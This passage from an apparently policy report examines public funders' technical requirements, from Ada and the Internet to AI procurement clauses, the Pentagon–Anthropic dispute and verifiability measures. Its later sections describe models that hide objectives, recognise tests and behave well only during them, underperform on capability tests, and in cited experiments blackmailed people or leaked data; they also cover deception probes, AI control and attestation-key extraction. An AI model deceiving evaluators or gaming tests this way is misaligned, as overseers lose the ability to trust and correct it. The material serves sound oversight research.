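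In November 1996, the National Research Council's committee recommended that the Defense Department keep requiring Ada for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, and drop the requirement for everything else. The department was planning to cut its support for Ada to almost nothing, and the committee told it to spend about $15 million a year on that support or end the requirement entirely. The committee believed that Ada produced better warfighting software at a lower lifetime cost, but it admitted that the data were too incomplete to settle the matter without expert judgement. Its members included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products.

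Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defence who had requested the review, went further than the committee. In April 1997, he announced that the department would remove the mandate for warfighting software too (Paige, 1997, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*). Project managers still had to consider Ada, but they no longer needed a waiver to choose another language. Some of Ada's suppliers thought this might help the language. A marketing executive at Rational Software, which sold Ada tools, said in a trade-press article by Keller that many engineers disliked Ada because it was mandatory.

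Ada has survived in software whose failure could kill people. ACM Queue describes its use in the Boeing 777's information management system and Boeing's plans to use it again in the airliner that became the 787. The University of Northern Iowa's *A Brief History of Ada* mentions its use in the control systems of French high-speed trains. More recently, NVIDIA published a process for writing safety-critical car software in Ada, including code in SPARK, a subset of the language designed for formal verification. In January 2026 AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, announced in *Surprising Places Where Ada Is Used* that Ada had entered the top ten of the PYPL index for the first time. The index measures how often people search for tutorials, so the ranking is better evidence of interest than of use.

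This outcome fits three of the conditions fairly well. The department had strong influence only over its own contractors, and it rarely enforced the rule even there. Most commercial programmers had little reason to want Ada, but makers of aircraft and trains had their own reasons to pay for software with fewer errors. Existing programs also stayed in Ada without further effort, since the department had about 50 million lines of it in weapon systems by the mid-1990s and no cheap way to translate them.

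Ada fits the condition about a working version less well, since it lasted despite poor early compilers. The wait for better ones did lasting damage, because many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and were unwilling to look again. But users with a strong enough need could wait while the department kept paying for improvements. A working version at the outset therefore seems to matter most where people have an acceptable alternative. Ada is a weak test in any case, because its history was well known before anyone applied these conditions to it.

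Ada also passes the test for crediting a funder, at least within its niche. The requirement came before the language existed, contractors had other languages to choose from, and civilian manufacturers adopted Ada even though the mandate did not apply to them. Without the department, those manufacturers would probably have found another way to catch errors, but it is unlikely they would have used Ada.

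### Whether funders only endorsed existing practice

Greenstein's history of the Internet suggests a different reading of the successful cases. He calls the early Internet a "collective invention", meaning that many people worked on it and regularly shared their improvements. No single user demanded it. Military buyers normally specify what a product must do and then order it, but ARPA picked talented researchers, agreed on broad goals with them and gave them wide freedom.

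The researchers also used the network every day, which quickly exposed bad ideas. The people who ran the local computers installed only the improvements they found useful. Robert Kahn told an interviewer that ARPA "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail", but every participant soon used email, and more than fifty people made important contributions to its standard design.

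Practitioners acted before the funders in other cases too. Two worm biologists were sharing unfinished DNA sequence before the genome funders required it, and the seL4 kernel existed before DARPA had it installed in a helicopter. By contrast, OSI, the Orange Book's higher classes and Ada all began with documents describing something most people could not yet use. The successful funders may have looked influential only because they backed what practitioners already liked.

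Public money mattered to the light-water reactor and, in Greenstein's account, to the Internet. Scientists at a government laboratory came up with the idea for the reactor, but no utility was building one, and the Navy funded development until a reactor met its needs. Greenstein finds that no private firm in the 1970s had a packet-switching project close to ARPA's in size, and that AT&T, IBM and Digital Equipment largely ignored the Internet's commercial potential in the late 1980s. He also thinks the military wanted a robust network from the start, though it could not have specified one in detail.

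The objection does change what funders deserve credit for. They often chose among existing practices, paid for the ones they chose over many years, and brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, such as the German sequencing laboratories. A funder that wants a property to last may therefore do better to start by finding people whose work already has it than by writing a specification.

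### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

Historians study the Internet and light water reactors because they lasted, and OSI and the Orange Book because they failed after a large public effort. They rarely write about requirements that disappeared quietly. Suppose governments had set 1,000 requirements and 20 had lasted. If historians wrote about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the 980 failures, their readers would think that 75 percent had lasted, when only 2 percent had.

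The same bias could make the four conditions look more reliable than they are. Some forgotten projects may have had a working version, a powerful funder and interested outsiders, and still had no lasting influence. The French network CYCLADES might have been one of them if the Internet's designers had not borrowed from it.

A fairer sample would start from a complete list, such as every federal information processing standard (the OSI purchasing rule was number 146) or every programme that ARPA began in a given year. Even then, the success rate would depend on the date of the count. In 2011, for example, Greenstein cited artificial intelligence as ARPA-funded research that had not worked out as well as planned.

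Comparisons within a case suffer less from this problem. The US government tried two ways of spreading interoperable networks within a decade, and the Navy tried both water and sodium as reactor coolants in its submarines. Forgotten projects don't affect these contrasts, although each rests on a single pair of attempts.

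## What public funders already require of AI, and how much influence they have

The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and private customers, so no government has as much influence over them as ARPA had over its contractors or the genome project's funders had over sequencing laboratories. Governments do attach conditions when they buy AI, pay for research on it or let researchers use government-run computers. Few of these conditions would help an outsider check whether a system is safe.

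### How small the public share is

The table pairs public and private figures of the same kind from roughly the same time.

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Research | About $3.3 billion, requested by US civilian agencies for AI research in the 2025 budget year | About $6.7 billion, spent by OpenAI on research and development in the first half of 2025 |
| Computing | Up to £2 billion, planned by the UK for public computing from 2025 to 2030 | About $400 billion, invested by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta in 2025 |
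| Sales | Up to $100 million a year, from a Pentagon agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 | About $14 billion, Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 |

OpenAI spent about twice as much on research in six months as the civilian agencies wanted for a year. The British plan equals about two and a half days of the four companies' investment, although their spending also includes things like Amazon's warehouses. In early 2026 they expected to invest about $650 billion that year, so the gap has probably widened.

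Even at its maximum value, the Pentagon agreement would have brought Anthropic less than 1 percent of its revenue. Civilian agencies have paid far less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. At that price, an agency that dislikes the product cannot put pressure on the supplier by withholding payment. The companies presumably hoped that staff would get used to the products and that agencies would later pay full price, so in this case the suppliers, rather than the funders, were trying to create lock-in.

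National AI plans elsewhere are also modest by these standards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put India's at about $1.25 billion and Brazil's at about $4.25 billion through 2028. Less than 0.5% of Brazil's budget, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

### Where governments have more weight

In some areas, which these totals don't show, a public body is the main customer or owns something that companies want. Governments are almost the only buyers of military AI, and the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. In England, a company that sells AI for reading medical scans can hardly ignore the National Health Service. Public archives hold most of the world's DNA sequences and protein structures, and the US Energy Department's laboratories have experimental data that nobody else has. University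 researchers who want to train a large model often depend on publicly funded computers because they can't afford to rent enough private ones.

Public funders also have influence over safety research done outside the companies, mainly because the field is so small. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a budget of about £66 million in 2025–26. A fund of £27 million can support a noticeable part of the academic work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but it would be a very small expense for a large company.

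Development banks and aid agencies may have the most unused influence. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a small number of these funders support most of the consequential AI in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, and that no major one requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in these regions over ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote for the Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. But they list the cases they counted, so readers can correct the figure if any are missing.

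### What US agencies can demand from suppliers

The White House budget office set the basic federal rules on AI in two memoranda in April 2025. In one, it told agencies to favour American AI, avoid depending on a single supplier and stop suppliers from training their models on non-public government data without consent. In the other, it told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, though a senior official can waive these steps. A presidential order that July added a political requirement that agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

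The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, then spent most of 2026 turning such aims into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. According to comments by the contractors' group CGP (2026), the draft also banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a licence in the draft that let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's own safety policies.

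After suppliers objected, GSA gave way on several points. In its June draft, it retreated from the broad licence and limited what suppliers would owe if the government ended a contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major complaints, including about the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

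The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it without first amending its regulations. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation after another round of public comment. GSA also planned to add it in November to its Schedule contracts, a catalogue from which agencies buy everyday goods and services.

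| Subject | What the October clause provides |
|---|---|
| Safety | The supplier must report a material weakening of the model's safety guardrails within seven days. The government may test the model for safety and stop using it at any time |
| Accuracy and neutrality | The supplier must make reasonable efforts to keep the model accurate and objective. The government may test it for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
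| National origin | Some limits on foreign control remain, but suppliers need not pass them down to fully open models, whose code and training data are public |
| Terms of use | The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service |

The safety provisions offer some protection, but not much. Suppose a supplier updates its model on 2 March, and the new version more often explains how to break into a computer network. The supplier has until 9 March to tell the agency, whose staff may have been using the new version all week. The supplier also has to report the change only if it notices it and considers it material. A supplier that doesn't test for this ability before each update could miss the change in good faith.

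The government's right to run its own tests is potentially more valuable, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's candour. But it provides no assurance until someone uses it, and most agencies have few people who could run the tests. The government can also add any factors it likes to the tests. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it means suppliers can't know in advance what they will have to show, which was one of the manufacturers' main complaints about the Orange Book.

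### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GSA dropped its demand for "any lawful" use, but the Pentagon insisted on a similar one. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept that term in full.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions, the company dropped most of them but kept those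 two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare it a supply-chain risk to the department, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

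Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts under different laws, with conflicting results. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of a separate law on supply-chain security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. One of the three judges dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because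 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

As a customer, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic, which could afford to lose the contract. The threat to its other business was much more serious. The company gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because firms that sell to the Pentagon would have to drop it. Anthropic still did not back down, but a smaller company might have. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about disagreeing publicly with the department.

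In the other cases, the funder asked for a property and suppliers decided whether to provide it. Here the supplier wanted a safety restriction and the customer wanted it removed. The Pentagon has a respectable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But a government that wants AI companies to accept safety requirements can't assume that all its agencies will favor more safety.

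Neither party could check what the other was doing. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block a forbidden use, so it had no technical way to enforce its restrictions. The Pentagon said it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. The department's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which suggests that the department cannot rule out hidden sabotage in the alternatives either. If it could reliably inspect a model, its trust in the manufacturer would matter much less.

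### Conditions on public research and computing

Research funders have more freedom to ask for openness, because their grant holders usually want to publish anyway. Funders' conditions vary widely, and most concern who may take part and what happens to the results.

The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. Under the presidential order, outside partners have to pass vetting and follow rules on cybersecurity, privacy, classified information and exports. The department must also settle who owns the resulting discoveries. These conditions mainly protect the government's data and property, and do little to show whether a partner's own models are safe. The department has some bargaining power, because the laboratories' data are hard to get elsewhere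 and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed agreements to take part by the end of 2025.

The main American programme for academic computing is the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation has led since 2024. It gives researchers free time on public and donated computers for open research, so they can't use it to develop a secret product. Its first call for projects favoured work on making AI safe and trustworthy. That preference affects which research gets support, but it places no duty on researchers who use the time for other work, such as studying protein folding.

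Britain's public AI computers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, are open to academics and smaller companies that apply with a suitable project. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 advanced chips, while xAI's private data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 in 2025. A leading company has no reason to accept conditions in return for time on the British machine, but for a university group it may be the only way to run a large experiment.

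The European Union began opening its public supercomputers to AI start-ups in 2024, with the stated aim of supporting trustworthy AI. This aim is hard to enforce because a start-up can sincerely promise trustworthy AI without producing any evidence that a funder could check. The EU's AI Act imposes binding safety duties, but these apply to companies that put AI on the European market, whether or not they have used a public supercomputer.

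The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million for research on how to keep advanced AI under control and detect when it misbehaves. In February 2026 the government announced that about 60 projects in eight countries would share £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Developers are not obliged to adopt what the researchers find. OpenAI's contribution suggests that at least one developer is interested, but it also means that the public fund partly depends on a company whose products the research may criticise.

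ARIA's and DARPA's verification programmes are unusual among these schemes in asking for evidence that others can check.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Many public bodies ask suppliers to describe their own AI products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, has a standard form for this, with 23 open questions about topics such as training data, performance and known limits. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well the form works. They collected the 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025, and two reviewers with AI expertise scored the answers on a three-point scale. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

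Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested its product on a publicly available data set, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two products.

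Even an accuracy figure may not help much. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about building permits. 90 percent of the questions are about opening hours and fees, and the rest are about how to appeal a refusal. A chatbot that got every routine question right and every question about appeals wrong would be 90 percent accurate, but a resident who relied on it could miss the deadline for an appeal.

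The interviews help explain the poor answers. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable catalogue, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Suppliers also worried that competitors or lawyers would use anything specific against them. The coalition mostly checks that a form is complete and leaves its members to judge whether the answers are good. Some public officials weren't looking for technical detail. One said they did not care about the programming, only about how the product would solve the problem.

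Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms alone can't support a judgement about a product but are useful for starting a conversation. A buyer who gets a vague answer at least knows what to ask next. That seems fair, though it assumes the buyer has the time and knowledge to ask. The study measured how much suppliers disclosed, so it can't show whether the products were good or bad. The suppliers had chosen to take part in the coalition's work, which suggests they were more willing to share information than most. Those interviewed had at most 200 staff. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google publish much longer reports on their models, but a city that buys from a small company is often using one of those models without being told much about it.

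### Three ways to avoid a requirement

A supplier that dislikes a public requirement can refuse the work. Anthropic did so over two clauses, and the Pentagon had other suppliers ready. For a requirement to change the whole industry, most of the leading companies would have to want public contracts more than they dislike the condition, or the government would need some other leverage over them. This is most likely where public buyers make up a large share of the market, because a company that makes AI only for hospitals or armies can't easily refuse public contracts.

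It can also make a separate version for the government. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its questions, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The commercial model's monitoring system can step in when it detects harmful activity, whereas the one on Claude Gov, the government version, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. There are good reasons for the difference, since an agency that studies dangerous diseases has to ask about them and intelligence work has to stay secret. But a requirement can therefore improve the government's version and leave the public's unchanged.

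Government purchases of AI may not have the same effect as the Navy's purchases of reactors. One reason is that an AI company can often adapt a finished model for one customer at a small fraction of the cost of training it, and keep selling the original to everyone else. Once American manufacturers had learned to build light water reactors, by contrast, they had no other design ready to sell to utilities.

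The third way is to comply on paper, as agencies did when they bought OSI software and left it unused. Audits can also be compliance on paper. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas completed audits of two public systems in Latin America and that neither report was ever released. One of the systems scored the risks facing 3.9 million children. Its audit found that it worked largely as a detector of poverty, which the public could not have learned just from knowing that an audit had taken place.

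GSA's clause also leaves room for paperwork to replace testing. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor shows compliance through its subcontracts, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. Baker Botts, writing about the first draft, gave the example of a company with 200 staff that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on a large developer's model, which the company rents under standard terms that it can't negotiate. The June draft required only due diligence in vetting AI subcontractors. The October clause requires "best efforts", but such a company still can't look inside the model. It can ask the developer for a signed statement and pass it on, and the department will then have a complete file even if nobody has tested the model for the job.

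## Safety and verifiability requirements that funders could set for AI now

A funder could require in a grant that an AI model have no hidden objectives, meaning goals that it pursues while appearing to pursue the ones its developers intended. That condition would be of little use today because nobody knows how to check it. Governments and developers mostly rely on behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks and examine what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can't support the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, however well evaluators carry them out.

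### What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

Suppose an auditor gives each of two models 3,000 tests. One has no hidden objective. The other has one, but it recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. Both pass every test. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that each model fails less than about once in 1,000 tries, but only in situations that resemble the tests. She can't tell the two models apart from these results, and another 3,000 tests won't help if the model with the hidden objective recognises those too.

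Some models already come close to this. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed people or leaked data when they faced conflicting goals, and could tell tests from real use. They also compared 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators can usually get. Those with the most ambitious safety claims depend on access to the model's internals, which evaluators rarely get. Seth and Sankarapu read the original text of only four of the 21, so the comparison is rough, but the argument about the two models doesn't depend on it.

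They consider behavioural tests adequate for many other claims. An evaluator who gets a model to write a working computer virus has shown that it can. Tests can also measure whether a model treats applicants from different groups differently, or still works when a question contains spelling mistakes. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because it might be performing below its ability during the test.

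They want evaluators to look for hidden objectives in the model's internal calculations. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to predict something about its answer, such as whether it is deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If deception is rare, most flagged answers will be honest. Among 100,000 answers of which 10 were deceptive, such a probe would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 1,000.

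Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other checks: switching off parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, and comparing the model before and after safety training. Evaluators would work in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where they could test the model without being able to copy it. Probes and smaller tests of this kind are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the full set is not yet practical for models with more than 400 billion. A funder could therefore pay for a pilot, but it would be too early to require models to pass the tests.

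A funder may not need to know a model's goals. Engineers can assume the worst about them and restrict what the model can do, for example by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Researchers call this AI control. Seth and Sankarapu object that laws often concern the model itself rather than the arrangements around it. This is a fair point about existing laws but a weak one against a funder, who can write a new condition about those arrangements. For example, a funder could require that an agent reach the internet only through a monitored gateway, which a checker can test in an afternoon. A capable model may still find a way around restrictions that stopped its predecessor, so someone has to keep trying to break them.

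### Five requirements in brief

Funders could write at least five requirements today that don't depend on knowing a model's intentions.

| Requirement | Wording in brief | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Critical software written by AI comes with a published specification and a proof that the software meets it | An outsider reruns the proof checker and confirms that the proof concerns the program in use |
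| Evaluator access | Independent evaluators get the access that the developer's own safety staff have, and the developer can't veto their reports | The evaluators publish what they asked for, what the developer refused and what it removed |
| Agent records and incident reports | Software records every action of an AI agent in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the recipient reports serious incidents within 72 hours | The funder compares the log with fingerprints it already holds, and the reports with the log |
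| Attesting chips | Chips in publicly bought clusters can produce signed evidence of the software they load | The buyer loads approved and altered software and sees whether the evidence differs |
| Documented training data | The recipient lists its training data and keeps hazardous data in a controlled system | A checker compares random files with the list and examines who opened the hazardous data |

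### Proofs for software that AI writes

A proof checker can verify a proof even if its author is untrusted, so requiring machine-checked proofs suits AI-written code unusually well. The requirement would make sense for small components that protect the rest of a system, such as a program that decides who may log in.

Rerunning the checker is easy but not enough, because proof languages usually let a programmer leave a gap to fill later, and a careless or dishonest supplier could leave one in. In Lean, for instance, the placeholder is the word "sorry". The condition should forbid placeholders and require a list of everything the proof assumes. The funder should also test the specification. An engineer from outside the project could write 20 deliberately faulty versions of the program, including one that locks everybody out. If any of them meets the specification, the specification is missing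 a requirement.

AI models can already write many small programs and prove them correct when people supply the specifications. ARIA planned to give each team a few million pounds, which is a guide to the cost of an ambitious project. A single small component should cost much less, and most of the money would pay people to write and review the specification.

The strongest objection to requiring proofs is that software changes constantly, and any change can invalidate the proof. AI weakens this objection because a model that wrote the original proof can often repair it overnight, but repairing the proof doesn't help if the specification is outdated.

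### Access for outside evaluators

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a model can do damage inside the company developing it long before release, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may recognise a test. It adds that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

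Legislation hasn't filled the gap. California's SB 1047 would have required outside safety checks, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The law that replaced it, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. In autumn 2026, however, the two leading American developers began voluntarily giving outside evaluators access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, including METR and two other research organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's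 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
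| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can't use what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

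All three evaluators may say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for further access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

OpenAI's other two assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but finds it well short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces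 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The first results from Anthropic show that evaluators' right to publish can reveal disagreements a company is unlikely to volunteer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

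Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although older terms allowed it to veto the review. Those reviewers had seen only an internal report. Evaluators with deeper access have more confidential material to leave out, so a funder that demands both deep access and full publication will probably have to accept less of one.

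Access is also expensive. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Each would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

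Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better than paying its evaluator directly, and it aims to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December. Governments should treat that proposal as one side's opening position. A public funder could start on a much smaller scale by paying evaluators to assess the projects it already supports.

The main objection is that good access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She also pointed out that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. A funder can require evaluators to publish their methods so that others with similar access can repeat the tests.

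### Records that nobody can quietly change

An AI agent can run programs, send messages and change files, so a record of its actions is often the only way to reconstruct what went wrong. The record is of little use if the people responsible can edit it.

A common safeguard against tampering with a log uses fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from text. Changing even one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Suppose an agent opens a file at 14:00, copies it at 14:01 and sends it to another machine at 14:02. The computer calculates the first fingerprint from the first log entry, and each later fingerprint from the new entry plus the previous fingerprint. If someone later deletes the entry that records the copying, the last fingerprint no longer matches the remaining entries.

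Someone who changes an entry could hide it by recalculating the whole chain. To limit this, the recipient sends the latest fingerprint to the funder every hour, so that at most an hour of entries can be rewritten unnoticed. The fingerprints don't reveal the log's contents to the funder. The agent must not write its own log, since it could leave things out. The gateway that carries out the agent's actions should write it instead.

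This technology is mature. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected most new website certificates unless their issuers had entered them in public logs that work on a similar principle. Storing an agent's logs is cheap and costs less than reading them. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each entry is 5 kilobytes, a year's log takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

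Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest how a public buyer could put such a demand into a contract. In their example, a clause for a system that helps officials handle cases requires that an official can override every AI recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Before accepting the system, the buyer would have typical users work through realistic cases. This would expose an override button that takes too long to use under pressure. The idea is sensible, but Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real purchase.

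Incident reporting is harder to get right because people may hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. American aviation partly solves this by letting pilots usually avoid a penalty if they report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days. Reporting deadlines for AI vary. For example, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens lives.

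The main objection to logging is privacy, since an agent that answers a hospital's email will record medical details in its log. The grant recipient can encrypt the log, limit who reads it, and delete old entries while keeping their cryptographic hashes. But it can't recover deleted entries from the hashes if a problem is found later, so the funder has to choose how long entries are kept.

### Chips that can attest to what they run

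Remote attestation lets a computer give someone elsewhere signed evidence of the software it has loaded. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key is supposed never to leave the chip.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.
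3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

Suppose a university has permission to train a model with a program whose fingerprint begins 7f3a. If someone removes the part that writes the safety log, the fingerprint changes to one beginning c912, and the verifier can block the job from starting. In practice, the verifier needs attestations from both the server's main processor, which covers the training program, and the AI chip, which covers its own built-in software.

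Attestation doesn't show that the approved program is safe, or what data it reads later. It also relies on a key staying secret. In October 2025, American university researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack also undermined attestation of the AI chips in the same server. The attacker needs to open the machine, so the threat is serious if a company or a hostile government owns it. The threat is smaller for a public cluster, where the user who might cheat normally has no access to the building.

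Nvidia has sold AI chips with attestation since the H100 came out in 2022, mainly so that cloud customers can protect confidential data. But Seth and Sankarapu still judge secure enclaves impractical for the largest models. Methods for producing evidence about an entire training run are at an earlier stage. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model during training, so that an inspector could later check whether the declared program and data could have produced it. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues published a design for a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and enforces agreed rules. Both are research proposals that a buyer can't order.

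American legislators have concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Later that year, Nvidia built optional software that can estimate a chip's location. Neither the Act's requirement nor Nvidia's software would let a funder check what a chip is running.

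The direct cost should be low where the chips already support attestation, but the protected mode can slow some work. A 5 percent slowdown on a £200 million cluster would waste about £10 million of computing. A funder could limit the protected mode to projects that need it.

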